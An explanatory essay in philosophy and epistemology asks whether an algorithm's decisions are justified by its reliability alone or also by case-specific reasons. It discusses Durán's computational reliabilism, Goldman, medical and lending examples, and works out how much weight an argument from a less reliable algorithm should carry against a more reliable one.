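# Whether the justificatory force of an algorithmic decision comes entirely from the reliability of the algorithm

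## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or a place in a queue. Many of these algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Philosophers working in epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and applied ethics study what justifies algorithmic decisions, meaning what entitles a person to accept an algorithm's output and act on it. Some hold that the algorithm's reliability is enough, while others hold that people also need reasons that bear on the particular case.

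A thought experiment illustrates the disagreement. Algorithm A gives the right answer 99% of the time. Algorithm B gives the right answer 80% of the time, but a second algorithm produces an argument for each of B's answers. A and B give different answers to the same question. The obvious choice is to accept A's answer and reject B's, whatever argument comes with it. If that is right, the argument adds no justificatory force, and all of that force comes from the reliability of the algorithms.

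Defenders of arguments like B's raised this case in 2026 as an objection to their own position. They do not accept its conclusion, because they think a good argument can sometimes show that A's answer is one of the 1% that are wrong. How good the argument must be can be calculated. They trace the view behind the objection to two works. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán and Nico Formanek had developed this theory for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019).

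The other work fits the label less well, so the pure form of the view is Durán's. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) want evidence of how well an algorithm performs, but they also want its operators to publish its goal and how they made that goal measurable, and to prove that they apply the same algorithm to everyone. An algorithm that served a worthless goal with great accuracy would fail their test.

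### Predictions, decisions and black boxes

Suppose a bank's algorithm takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns either "will repay" or "will default". That output is a prediction, which turns out true or false, whereas refusing the loan is a decision. To get from the prediction to a decision, the bank has to settle other matters, such as how much risk it should take and what it owes applicants, so two banks could accept the same prediction and treat the applicant differently.

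The outputs of some algorithms already amount to decisions. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) compares a medical algorithm that estimates when a patient will die with one that allocates donated organs to the people waiting for them. Later events will show whether the estimate was accurate, but not whether the allocation was right, because that depends on what counts as a fair way to share out organs.

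Reliability is the share of an algorithm's outputs that are correct, and it is always relative to a kind of question, a population and conditions of use. Suppose the bank runs its algorithm on 1,000 past loans, and the algorithm correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid in 950 cases. The algorithm is then 95% reliable at predicting repayment among people this bank used to lend to. The bank has learned much less about the algorithm's reliability for applicants like those it used to turn away, because it has no record of whether those people would have repaid.

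Figures like this do not always hold in other places. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though press reports found that IBM's claims about it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or nearly matched, the best judgement of local clinicians.

A single percentage, such as "99% reliable", also counts every error equally and leaves open whether some errors are worse than others. Loi and colleagues describe a stadium that scans faces at the gate to keep terrorists out. If the vendor maximises the share of correct classifications, it in effect treats letting in one terrorist as no worse than turning away one harmless visitor.

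An algorithm is a black box, or opaque, if people cannot follow how it gets from a given input to its output, even when they can inspect its parts. Durán separates two aspects of this difficulty. An algorithm may have so many interacting elements that people can say little about how it sorts its data, and they may be unable to tell which of those elements mattered for a particular output. If the bank's algorithm is a neural network (a program whose numerical settings a computer adjusts by working through examples), the bank can print out every setting and still not know why the algorithm classified a certain applicant as "will default".

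*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer 2024) lists what users of a black-box algorithm can still know: the data on which engineers trained it, the definition of success, and, if someone has tested it on fresh data, how often it succeeds under given conditions. From this, users can infer that an output probably matches the target, but not that the algorithm calculates the target, since it may reach the same answers in some other way.

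### Three questions behind "is it justified?"

Muralidharan and colleagues build their discussion around Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to see the birth of her granddaughter in about six months. Her physician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option for her. He enters her details into a black-box algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts both how long patients live and how well. The algorithm recommends palliative care, which eases symptoms without attacking the disease. Studies have shown that patients do better, on average, when treatment follows the algorithm's recommendations than when it follows physicians' unaided judgement. Bob cannot tell Alice why the algorithm recommended palliative care, but he recommends it anyway.

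Bob has epistemic justification if he is entitled to believe the algorithm's output, that palliative care will give Alice more quality-adjusted years. On some accounts, a belief is justified in this sense if the person formed it in a reliable way, and on others if the evidence supports it well. The studies give Bob a good deal of epistemic justification on either account.

Whether palliative care is the right treatment for Alice is a question of normative justification. Muralidharan and colleagues hold that the answer depends on how well the treatment fits her concerns and values. The algorithm's output could be true and the treatment still wrong for her, because she would endure great suffering for the sake of one particular day. The medical experts who help to train such an algorithm decide what counts as a correct answer, and this may not match what Alice wants, so an algorithm that is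 99% reliable by its designers' standard can be much less reliable by hers.

Another question is whether Bob can justify the treatment to Alice. Interpersonal justification means giving another person reasons for a decision in terms they can understand. To show that this is a separate matter, Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a physician who has known his patient for thirty years, chooses a treatment without discussing it with her, and tells her to trust him. He is right about what suits her, and she has every reason to believe he is. Muralidharan and colleagues still find him objectionably authoritarian, because he has taken over a choice about her body and given her nothing to deliberate with.

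Some people will object to this physician less than they do. The case still separates the questions, because the patient has a well-founded belief and a suitable treatment but could not say why the treatment suits her. She doesn't necessarily lack evidence. She knows what she cares about, and she needs him to explain how this treatment serves it.

Durán says he means epistemic justification, so a critic who argues that Bob owes Alice an account of her treatment has not yet contradicted him. The thought experiment about A and B can be misunderstood in the same way, because "justificatory force" could refer to the justification of a belief, the justification of an act, or what one person owes another.

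### Three things that go by the name of explanation

"Explanation" is just as hard to define. Babic and colleagues give the example of Steve, who asks his bank for an explanation after a black-box algorithm turns down his loan application.

The bank might try to tell Steve how the algorithm reached its output. This is easy if the model simply multiplies his income by one fixed weight and his debts by another, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, because the bank can show him the calculation. Such an account is a faithful explanation if it correctly reports what the algorithm did. Nobody can give a faithful explanation of a black box's output.

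The bank can instead produce an approximation. LIME, one of the leading programs for this, uses the black box and Steve's case to build a second, much simpler model after the fact. The simple model is chosen so that Steve is refused on it too. The bank then uses it to explain that Steve would have got the loan if his income had been higher by a certain amount. Babic and colleagues point out that another applicant, Stacey, would get a simple model with different weights. The weights differ because each simple model approximates the black box only near one applicant's case, just as a straight line can run close to a curve near one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

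The bank might instead give Steve an argument that the refusal was correct. For example, it might say that his repayments already take up 60% of his income and that borrowers in that position seldom keep up with a further loan. This argument isn't about how the algorithm reached its decision, which may have depended on Steve's postcode. It is a good argument if its premises are true and support the conclusion. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a hypothetical system, Justifiable AI, that would set out considerations of this kind for physician and patient to discuss. The second algorithm attached to B is this type of system.

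LIME's simple model and the argument about Steve's debts are both secondary explanations, which a second system produces after the output exists. They are therefore easy to confuse, but a good objection to one may not apply to the other. Durán mainly objects to transparency, by which he means methods that link an algorithm's inner workings to its outputs, and he counts LIME among them. The argument about Steve's debts does not describe inner workings. Under Durán's definition, with its "if and only if", such an argument cannot contribute to justification, but that follows from the definition and not from his objections to transparency.

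### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers distinguish the normative reasons that justify a decision from the motivating reasons that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes normative reasons, roughly, as those that a well-informed and impartial observer would judge to favour or justify an action. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour the action and that guide her in acting.

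Babic and colleagues illustrate this with John, who suspects that he has caught a disease that spreads through blood. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time because he knows that the service will test it and tell him the result. His doctor could do the same test, but he cannot be bothered to go. John's wish to find out is his motivating reason. It explains his donation but does not justify it, since he has exposed other patients to a risk that a visit to the doctor would have avoided. Conversely, a normative reason need not motivate the person who acts. If another student gives healthy blood only to impress a friend, patients' need for blood is a normative reason for her donation even though it never crossed her mind.

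Courts use the same distinction. An American appellate judge reviewing a ruling asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. She may privately suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, just tends to side with the police, but Babic and colleagues note that this suspicion makes no legal difference.

An algorithm has no motives, so the first of these terms fits it only loosely. The nearest equivalent is whatever in its workings caused the output. The correct-making features of a decision are the facts that make the output correct, whether or not the algorithm used them. In Alice's case, they would include the side effects she can expect, the time chemotherapy would gain her, and what she hopes to do with that time. An argument like those that accompany B's answers is an attempt to state such features.

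### Where the two sides part

A normative reason for a belief is something that counts in favour of it. Someone who knows that A is right 99% of the time therefore has a strong reason to believe A's next answer. So the dispute is not between people who ask for reasons and people who do without them.

If the bank knows only that the algorithm is 95% reliable overall, that figure supports "will default" for Steve exactly as much as it supports "will repay" for Stacey, and it would support the opposite outputs equally well. The share of Steve's income that goes on repayments is a fact about Steve, but the 95% figure is not about either applicant in particular. The disagreement is over whether a general reason of this kind is enough to justify a decision without any reasons specific to the applicant.

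The appeal to reliability also has a looser and a stricter reading. Durán's definition requires the algorithm to be reliable but doesn't require the user to know that it is, so a clerk who trusted a reliable algorithm because he liked its name would satisfy it. The objection built on A and B is stricter because it appeals to knowledge of the two percentages. This is probably closer to what most people mean when they say they trust a system because of its record.

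On the reliability view, all the justification for accepting an algorithm's output comes from the algorithm's reliability, or from knowing that it is reliable. On the reasons view, justification also requires considerations that show why this particular output is correct.

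## Why might knowing that an algorithm is reliable be enough?

The reliability view is an application of process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman put this theory forward in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Applied to algorithms, it supports the following argument:

1. How well justified a belief is depends only on how reliable the process behind it is at yielding true beliefs.
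2. When someone accepts an algorithm's output, the process behind the resulting belief is exactly as reliable as the algorithm.
3. So how well justified that person is in believing the output depends only on how reliable the algorithm is.
4. An explanation that a second system produces afterwards leaves the output as it was, so it does not make the algorithm any more reliable.
5. So the explanation adds nothing to the justification for believing the output.

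The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks explanations add something has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4. Premise 2 holds only for people who accept every output of the algorithm. Someone who reads the explanations and rejects some outputs because of them is using a different process, which may be more or less reliable than the algorithm alone.

### Goldman's theory of justified belief

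Goldman reached the first premise by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, which are generally true. He inferred that reliability makes the difference. Reliability comes in degrees, as justification does. Jones's belief that he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he glimpsed the animal from far away, and people make more mistakes about things they glimpse from far away. A process need not be perfect to justify a belief, so a justified belief can be false.

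Goldman thinks a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot say what justifies it, though philosophers had often assumed otherwise. Someone may have learned a fact from compelling evidence and then forgotten the evidence. She could not defend the belief if asked, but Goldman thinks it can still be justified, because memory has preserved its original justification. This view appeals to people who want to rely on black boxes. If a belief can be justified when the believer has no reasons to offer, a lack of reasons for an algorithm's output may not matter.

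However, Goldman's theory does not fit algorithms as easily as premise 2 suggests. He counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief, though he admits some hesitation about this. A bank's computer is outside the clerk who uses it, so the relevant process is whatever leads her from the words on the screen to a belief.

Suppose she simply believes whatever the algorithm prints. Goldman discusses the similar habit of believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, the habit would never produce a false belief, but Goldman says we would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. He suggests ruling the habit out because it works on only one kind of belief, beliefs about what the Pope has asserted. The same reason seems to rule out a habit of believing one particular algorithm.

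The clerk might instead infer that Steve will default from her beliefs that the algorithm printed "will default" and that its outputs are usually correct. Goldman holds that reasoning of a generally sound kind leads to a justified belief if the beliefs it starts from are justified. If she reasons this way, the clerk needs a justified belief that the algorithm is reliable, and its actual reliability is not enough.

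### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek went further than Goldman by treating the computer itself as the process. According to *Grounds for trust*, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable. They were responding to the sceptical worry that a simulation runs through too many steps for anyone to check, whereas a mathematician can justify a theorem by checking each step of the proof. If checking the steps were the only way to justify a result, researchers would not be justified in believing most results of computational science. Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification has to come from outside the simulation.

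Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements, compare models built in different ways, look at which methods have worked or failed in the past, and draw on expert knowledge. As an example of comparing models, they describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into a grid. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, which gives researchers a reason to trust the timing. In the grid simulation, 5% to 10% more of the population was infected, which the researchers attributed to its assumption that people mix more evenly than they really do.

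Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. In the version of his chapter published in 2026, he requires a "reliable algorithmic system" where he had earlier written "reliable algorithm", because he also counts the people and practices around a program. A reliable system produces true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its makers must have built and maintained it in line with reliability indicators. These are methods, measurements and practices outside an algorithm's workings that give evidence of its reliability. He sorts them into three types:

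- Technical performance. The makers of a program that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease.
- Scientific practice. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, draws on known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán thinks this output was better justified than the same suggestion would have been if it had come from a program that only found patterns in data.
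- The social construction of reliability, by which he means scrutiny from scientists and other communities. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immune systems. The debate helped to settle which patients the result applied to.

Durán does not think a high success rate alone makes an algorithm reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on over 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It classified about 95% of them correctly, but Durán considers it unreliable. He points out that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully, and doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. He also objects that the network has no connection with what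 social scientists and psychologists know about crime.

The doubts about data fit the reliability view easily, because they are reasons to think that the network would be right less than 95% of the time on new faces. The complaint about social science fits less well, because Durán says that the predictions would lack scientific merit "however accurate" they were. Even if he knew that algorithm A was right 99% of the time, he would want to know how its answers relate to the rest of human knowledge before he called it reliable.

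The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single egregious mistake, such as identifying the wrong person as a criminal suspect, can stop people from treating an algorithm as reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that some mistakes are just bad luck. He proposes rerunning the algorithm under similar conditions, because a mistake that recurs is probably systematic. But this test will rarely show that a mistake was bad luck, since many classifiers always return the same output for the same input and so will repeat nearly all their mistakes.

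To deal with systematic mistakes, Durán wants people to look for indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. His example of a missing indicator comes from NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán thinks her physicians should have checked her medical history, and he recommends such checks for critical outputs. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the reliability view, because the physicians would have found the mistake by learning something about Kathryn that they couldn't have learned from a success rate, however precise.

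### Why Durán rejects transparency

Durán has two arguments against relying on transparency. One is that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. Wu and Zhang could show that their network measured the curve of a man's mouth and the distance between his eyes. This would explain why the network classified him as a criminal, but it would not be evidence that he is one.

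*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), which applies computational reliabilism to medicine, gives the other argument. Suppose a black box classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, and a hospital adds a second program to show how a mole's size, shape and colour led to the classification. The doctor sees an appealing picture, such as a heatmap, but the second program may have ignored something that affected the black box's classification. She cannot tell, because the second program is opaque too. If she needs a transparent system before she can be justified in believing anything about the black box, someone will have to make the second program transparent as well, which would take a third program, and so on without end.

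This is a good argument against the view that all justification comes from transparency. It does not show that explanations are worthless, because people can stop the regress by testing the second program, as Durán recommends doing with the black box. The hospital could alter the features that the second program picks out and see whether the black box's output changes. If the second program does well on many such tests, the doctor has good grounds for believing what it shows her.

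Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They say transparency can serve as a reliability indicator alongside the others. In one passage they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. That is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

The regress also has less force against the second algorithm attached to B, because that algorithm does not describe inner workings. People can often check an argument without knowing how its author came up with it. In the argument about Steve's debts, for instance, the bank can look up his repayments and how often similar borrowers default. The regress returns only when people have to take a premise on trust, such as when it rests on data they cannot see.

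### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers a more practical argument for the reliability view. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, and trials show that it relieves pain, but pharmacologists still disagree about how it works. Few people would refuse the drug for that reason. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends opaque algorithms by pointing out that medicine relies on such treatments.

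According to London, his opponents think that experts must be able to justify their decisions by showing how they rest on the field's principles and on knowledge of the causes at work. He replies that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so verifying that a treatment works can matter more than being able to explain why. People who accept this about drugs but insist on explanations from algorithms seem to be applying a double standard.

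The comparison is convincing about mechanisms, but a doctor who prescribes paracetamol still has reasons for choosing it. She knows that her patient has a headache and that the drug relieves headaches. She also knows what would count against it, such as liver disease. Bob, the physician whose algorithm recommended palliative care for Alice, is in a worse position because he does not know which facts about Alice favour that treatment.

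A defender of London could answer that researchers can test the practice of following an algorithm in trials, as they do with drugs. Bob has evidence of this kind, but it gives him the same reason for every patient and every recommendation. So London's argument works well against people who want to know how the algorithm reached its output, but less well against those who want to know what makes the output right for Alice.

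### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò ask operators to publish an algorithm's goal and performance, and to prove that they apply it consistently. They call this design publicity. It does not involve explaining individual outputs, which is probably why they look like supporters of the reliability view.

Their argument draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair procedure can make its results just. They argue that if a bank pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree and treats every applicant by the same method, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on false predictions. The bank could be justified in refusing Steve a loan even if he would have repaid it.

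So Loi and colleagues think the refusal can be justified without an explanation specific to Steve, but not by reliability alone. They want the evidence to be public, so they would not be satisfied with an algorithm that was reliable without anyone knowing it.

### Does anyone have to know that the algorithm is reliable?

On the looser reading of the reliability view, an algorithm's decision is justified if the algorithm is reliable, while on the stricter reading the justification comes from people's evidence that it is reliable.

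Two older thought experiments show why the difference matters. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Keith Lehrer later described Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know that a surgeon has put a device in his head. The device senses the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it, which he accepts without wondering where they come from.

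If reliability is enough for justification, Norman and Truetemp are both justified in their beliefs. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since the two men have no more reason to trust these beliefs than to trust a hunch. In *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, Rabinowitz (2006) counts clairvoyance among the three most important problems for Goldman, because it indicates that a belief can come from a reliable process without being justified.

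The same problem arises with algorithms. Suppose a clerk finds an unlabelled program on an old office computer. When he types in a loan applicant's details, it prints "will repay" or "will default". It is right 99% of the time, but the clerk doesn't know who wrote it or whether anyone has tested it. For all he knows, it prints its answers at random. It would be odd to say that he is justified in believing them.

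The two readings also disagree when a program is less reliable than the evidence suggests. Suppose a second clerk uses a program that a respected auditor has certified as 99% reliable. The auditor made a mistake that the clerk could not have discovered, and the program is right only 60% of the time. Her belief is poorly justified if justification depends on the program's actual reliability, but she has done nothing wrong if it depends on her evidence.

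For both clerks, it seems more natural to say that the justification comes from evidence of reliability. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) defend a general theory of this kind, on which the quality of a person's evidence determines whether her belief is justified. But a supporter of the reliability view who adopts this theory must give up Premise 1 of the argument, that justification depends only on how reliable the process is. An algorithm's record is then one piece of evidence, and a sound argument about Steve's debts is another. The supporter can no longer dismiss the argument about Steve's debts simply because it leaves the algorithm's reliability unchanged. She would have to show that it adds little or nothing to what the record already supports, and that depends on how strong the argument is and how good the record is.

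Durán is hard to place on either side. On his definition, the clerk with the unlabelled program could be justified if its unknown makers had done their work well. But Durán and Formanek criticise Goldman for not asking whether people are entitled to regard a process as reliable. They give the example of a simulation that uses random numbers supplied by another program. If those numbers are not random, researchers cannot trust the simulation's results, so the reliability of one process depends on that of another.

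*Grounds for trust* argues in two steps. First, a researcher can be justified in believing a result because a reliable simulation produced it, without also having to justify the method. Second, if she thinks that a particular way of testing simulations is reliable, she must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

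In his reply to Humphreys, Durán also makes a user's justification depend partly on what she is in a position to find out. He says she may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available to her that would lead her to give up her belief. His example is someone who trusts a network like Wu and Zhang's because of the facial measurements it uses. If she could use a standard based on theories of crime instead, she is no longer entitled to rely on the measurements.

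So Durán's definition commits him to the claim that reliability is enough, but his indicators make most sense as evidence for people who want to know whether to trust a system. Norman would not need the indicators, because on Durán's definition his clairvoyance already justifies his beliefs. Perhaps Durán's best option is to say that somebody must have good reasons to think the system is reliable, though not necessarily the person who uses it. A nurse could then rely on tests she has never read, provided the hospital or the makers have read them. Durán would still need to explain why other people's evidence justifies her belief.

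### Believing an output and acting on it

Even if reliability is enough to justify a belief, it may not be enough to justify an action. Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that a physician needs a justified belief in an algorithm's results before acting on them, but that this belief alone does not justify acting.

They give the example of an algorithm that detects when a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never need them. Both groups believe the algorithm and say they are putting safety first. The first group will treat some babies unnecessarily, and the second may treat some too late. The prediction does not settle which risk to take, and a more accurate one might not either.

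This limit protects computational reliabilism from some objections. A critic might say that a black box that ranks treatments by survival time will override patients who care more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem comes from offering patients only one option, and would remain even if the algorithm were transparent. They suggest that such systems should list several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that physicians and patients can choose. The physician then has to explain the treatments, without having to explain the algorithm.

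The line between believing and acting is not always so clear, even in their own examples. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and they say medical staff are justified in trusting that a dose is right because the system is reliable. But whether a dose is right depends on how much harm from side effects is worth accepting for a better chance against the cancer. Believing that the dose is right therefore involves a value judgement, which the system's reliability is helping to justify along with a prediction.

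Three commentaries on the article raised further doubts, including whether computational reliabilism could replace transparency. Durán and Jongsma replied in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that transparency has the regress problem and their own theory does not, and they stressed that people can add new indicators to their list. One commentator, Grote, had discussed ways to estimate how uncertain an algorithm's outputs are. Durán and Jongsma accept these as an indicator, though they agree with him that such estimates are not enough to establish trust by themselves. If a system gives a separate estimate for each patient, however, the physician learns something that she could not learn from its overall success rate. Two patients could receive the same diagnosis from the same algorithm, and she would have reason to trust one diagnosis more than the other.

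Grote and Véliz et al. also pointed out that it is unclear how much weight black boxes should have in treatment decisions. Durán and Jongsma agree that this is an open question and that there is little empirical evidence about it. They also agree with Lang that expecting physicians to become programmers would be too demanding. But they think physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable given the diagnostic procedure, and should understand the input data and its quality. A physician who meets this standard can sometimes tell that a particular output is wrong, which she could not do if she knew only how often the algorithm is right.

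## Which answer should one accept when the two algorithms disagree?

Anyone who knows only how reliable the two algorithms are should accept A's answer, but with slightly less than 99% confidence, because B's disagreement is evidence against it. The philosophers who raised the case gave the two percentages but did not calculate how much B's disagreement should lower that confidence. The calculations below are original to this report.

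Suppose a bank wants to know whether Steve will repay a loan. A's output is "will repay" and B's is "will default", so exactly one of them is right. To keep the sums simple, suppose that half of all applicants would repay and that each algorithm is equally good at recognising both kinds of applicant. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, which means that B is right 80% of the time whether or not A is right. Then:

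- A is right and B is wrong with probability 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198.
- B is right and A is wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008.

Out of 1,000 applicants, the algorithms would disagree on 206, and A would be right in 198 of those cases. So A would be right in 96.1% of disagreements, odds of 24.75 to 1.

### What happens if the algorithms share mistakes

A's answer is the better bet even if the two algorithms' mistakes are not independent, as may be the case with real algorithms. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, A makes 10 mistakes and B makes 200. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so shared mistakes never appear as disagreements. If they share no mistakes, A is right in 200 disagreements and B in 10, so the odds are 20 to 1 in A's favor. These are the lowest odds possible, because each shared mistake reduces both numbers by one and so raises the odds. With eight shared mistakes,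 for example, the odds are 192 to 2, or 96 to 1.

Shared mistakes also limit how useful B's arguments can be, because B can correct A only where A is wrong and B is right. Large language models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three of them on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

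Enough independent algorithms like B can outweigh A. In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush showed that the best way to combine independent advisers of known reliability is to weight each adviser's vote by the logarithm of the odds that the adviser is right, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. The odds are 99 to 1 for A and 4 to 1 for B, and 99 divided by 4 gives the 24.75 above. If three independent algorithms like B all disagreed with A, their combined odds would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is still less than 99. A fourth would bring them to 256, and it would then be reasonable to reject A's answer without looking at any arguments.

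Agreement among four algorithms would be much weaker evidence if they tended to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and a good argument might reveal which one when counting votes does not.

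### How B's argument could defeat A's answer

Defenders of arguments like B's reply that the right response to a disagreement depends on the content of the argument. A is right in 99% of relevantly similar cases, but B's argument may reveal a defeater, a fact about this case that weakens or removes the justification for accepting A's answer. Someone who knows about the defeater can no longer treat 99% as the probability that A is right. That probability could be much lower, or even zero if the evidence for B's answer is conclusive.

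Suppose B's argument is that Steve's employer closed last week, after the bank had collected the data that A used. Most of the applicants in A's record had not recently lost their jobs. A may be much less reliable for people who have, so applying the 99% figure to Steve would be a mistake.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes a similar case. A weather forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of rain, but she does not know that you have been seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgement, you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her.

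However, a fact that counts against A's answer isn't always a defeater, because A may have taken it into account already. The argument that Steve spends 60% of his income on repayments sounds damaging, but A probably had his income and debts as inputs. To find out whether the fact matters, the bank could look at earlier applicants with similar debts for whom A's output was "will repay". If 97 out of 100 of them repaid, the bank has little reason to doubt A's answer about Steve. If only 30 did, it should reject the answer. (This test uses a success rate, which raises the question of whether a defeater is anything more than information about reliability.)

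### How good the argument has to be

A defeater is convincing when someone has verified it, but people who check an argument sometimes accept a bad one. How strongly a successful check supports a claim is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an employee of the bank examines B's argument whenever the algorithms disagree, and the argument passes if she finds nothing wrong with it. Let *p* be the share of B's arguments that pass when B is right, and *q* the share that pass when A is right. Before she examines the argument, the odds are 24.75 to 1 that A is right. A pass divides those odds by *p*/*q*, so B's answer becomes more probable than A's only if *p* is more than 24.75 times *q*.

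The bank could adopt the policy of accepting A's answer unless B disagrees and its argument passes, in which case it switches to B's answer. It then corrects some of A's mistakes and loses some of A's correct answers, so the share of its answers that are right is

0.99 + 0.008*p* − 0.198*q*.

| Arguments that pass when B is right (*p*) | Arguments that pass when A is right (*q*) | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 questions | Correct answers lost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy |
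|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.2 | 19.8 | 97.7% |
| 90% | 2% | 7.2 | 4.0 | 99.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 8 | 0 | 99.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 8 | 198 | 80.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 198 | 79.2% |

The bank would do better to ignore B than to follow an employee who passes 90% of the good arguments and only 10% of the bad ones, even though she seems competent. A is right in so many more of the disagreements than B that passing even 10% of the bad arguments introduces more mistakes than she corrects. She improves on A's 99% only if she passes far fewer bad arguments, as in the second row.

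The bank can gain at most 0.8 percentage points of accuracy and lose at most 19.8. The gain is more valuable than it looks, because it would remove eight of A's ten mistakes. The bank would lose the full 19.8 points only if an employee rejected every good argument and accepted every bad one. An employee who accepted every argument would end up with B's accuracy of 80%.

Defenders of B's arguments are optimistic about *q* because they think any argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake. They expect that when B is wrong, its argument will usually contain an invented fact, omit a defeater or draw a conclusion that does not follow. This is true of a deductive argument, because valid reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. But the argument about Steve's debts is probabilistic. If 85% of borrowers in his position default, its premises are true and its reasoning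 is good even if Steve is one of the 15% who would repay. An expert who never made a mistake could still pass the argument. So *q* depends both on how strong the available evidence is and on how good people are at spotting errors, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Evidence can count without changing the answer

B's argument can have justificatory force even if one should always accept A's answer, contrary to what the objection assumes. Over 1,000 questions, the employee who passes 90% of good arguments and 10% of bad ones would pass 27 of B's arguments, and A would be right in 19.8 of those cases. A pass therefore lowers the probability that A is right from 96% to 73%. She should still accept A's answer, but B's argument gives her a good reason to be less sure of it.

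Supporters of the reliability view would agree that someone who knows B is right 80% of the time has some reason to believe B's answers, even though this reason is too weak to overturn A's answer. If being outweighed meant having no force, B's reliability would have no force either.

A drop from 96% to 73% can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose the algorithms classify moles, and A outputs "harmless" while B outputs "cancerous". A patient who learned of a 27% chance of cancer would want a biopsy, even though "harmless" was still the more probable answer. A bank could use B's arguments to decide which applications to review again, without immediately switching to B's answer.

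### Arguments that prove an answer

Some arguments can settle a disagreement with any algorithm, however reliable. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) discusses certifying algorithms, which produce a "witness" along with each output. A simple program, the checker, can use this information to confirm that the output is correct.

One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. Suppose that for 252 and 198, A's answer is 9, while B's is 18 with the witness 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 18. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 18, and A is wrong.

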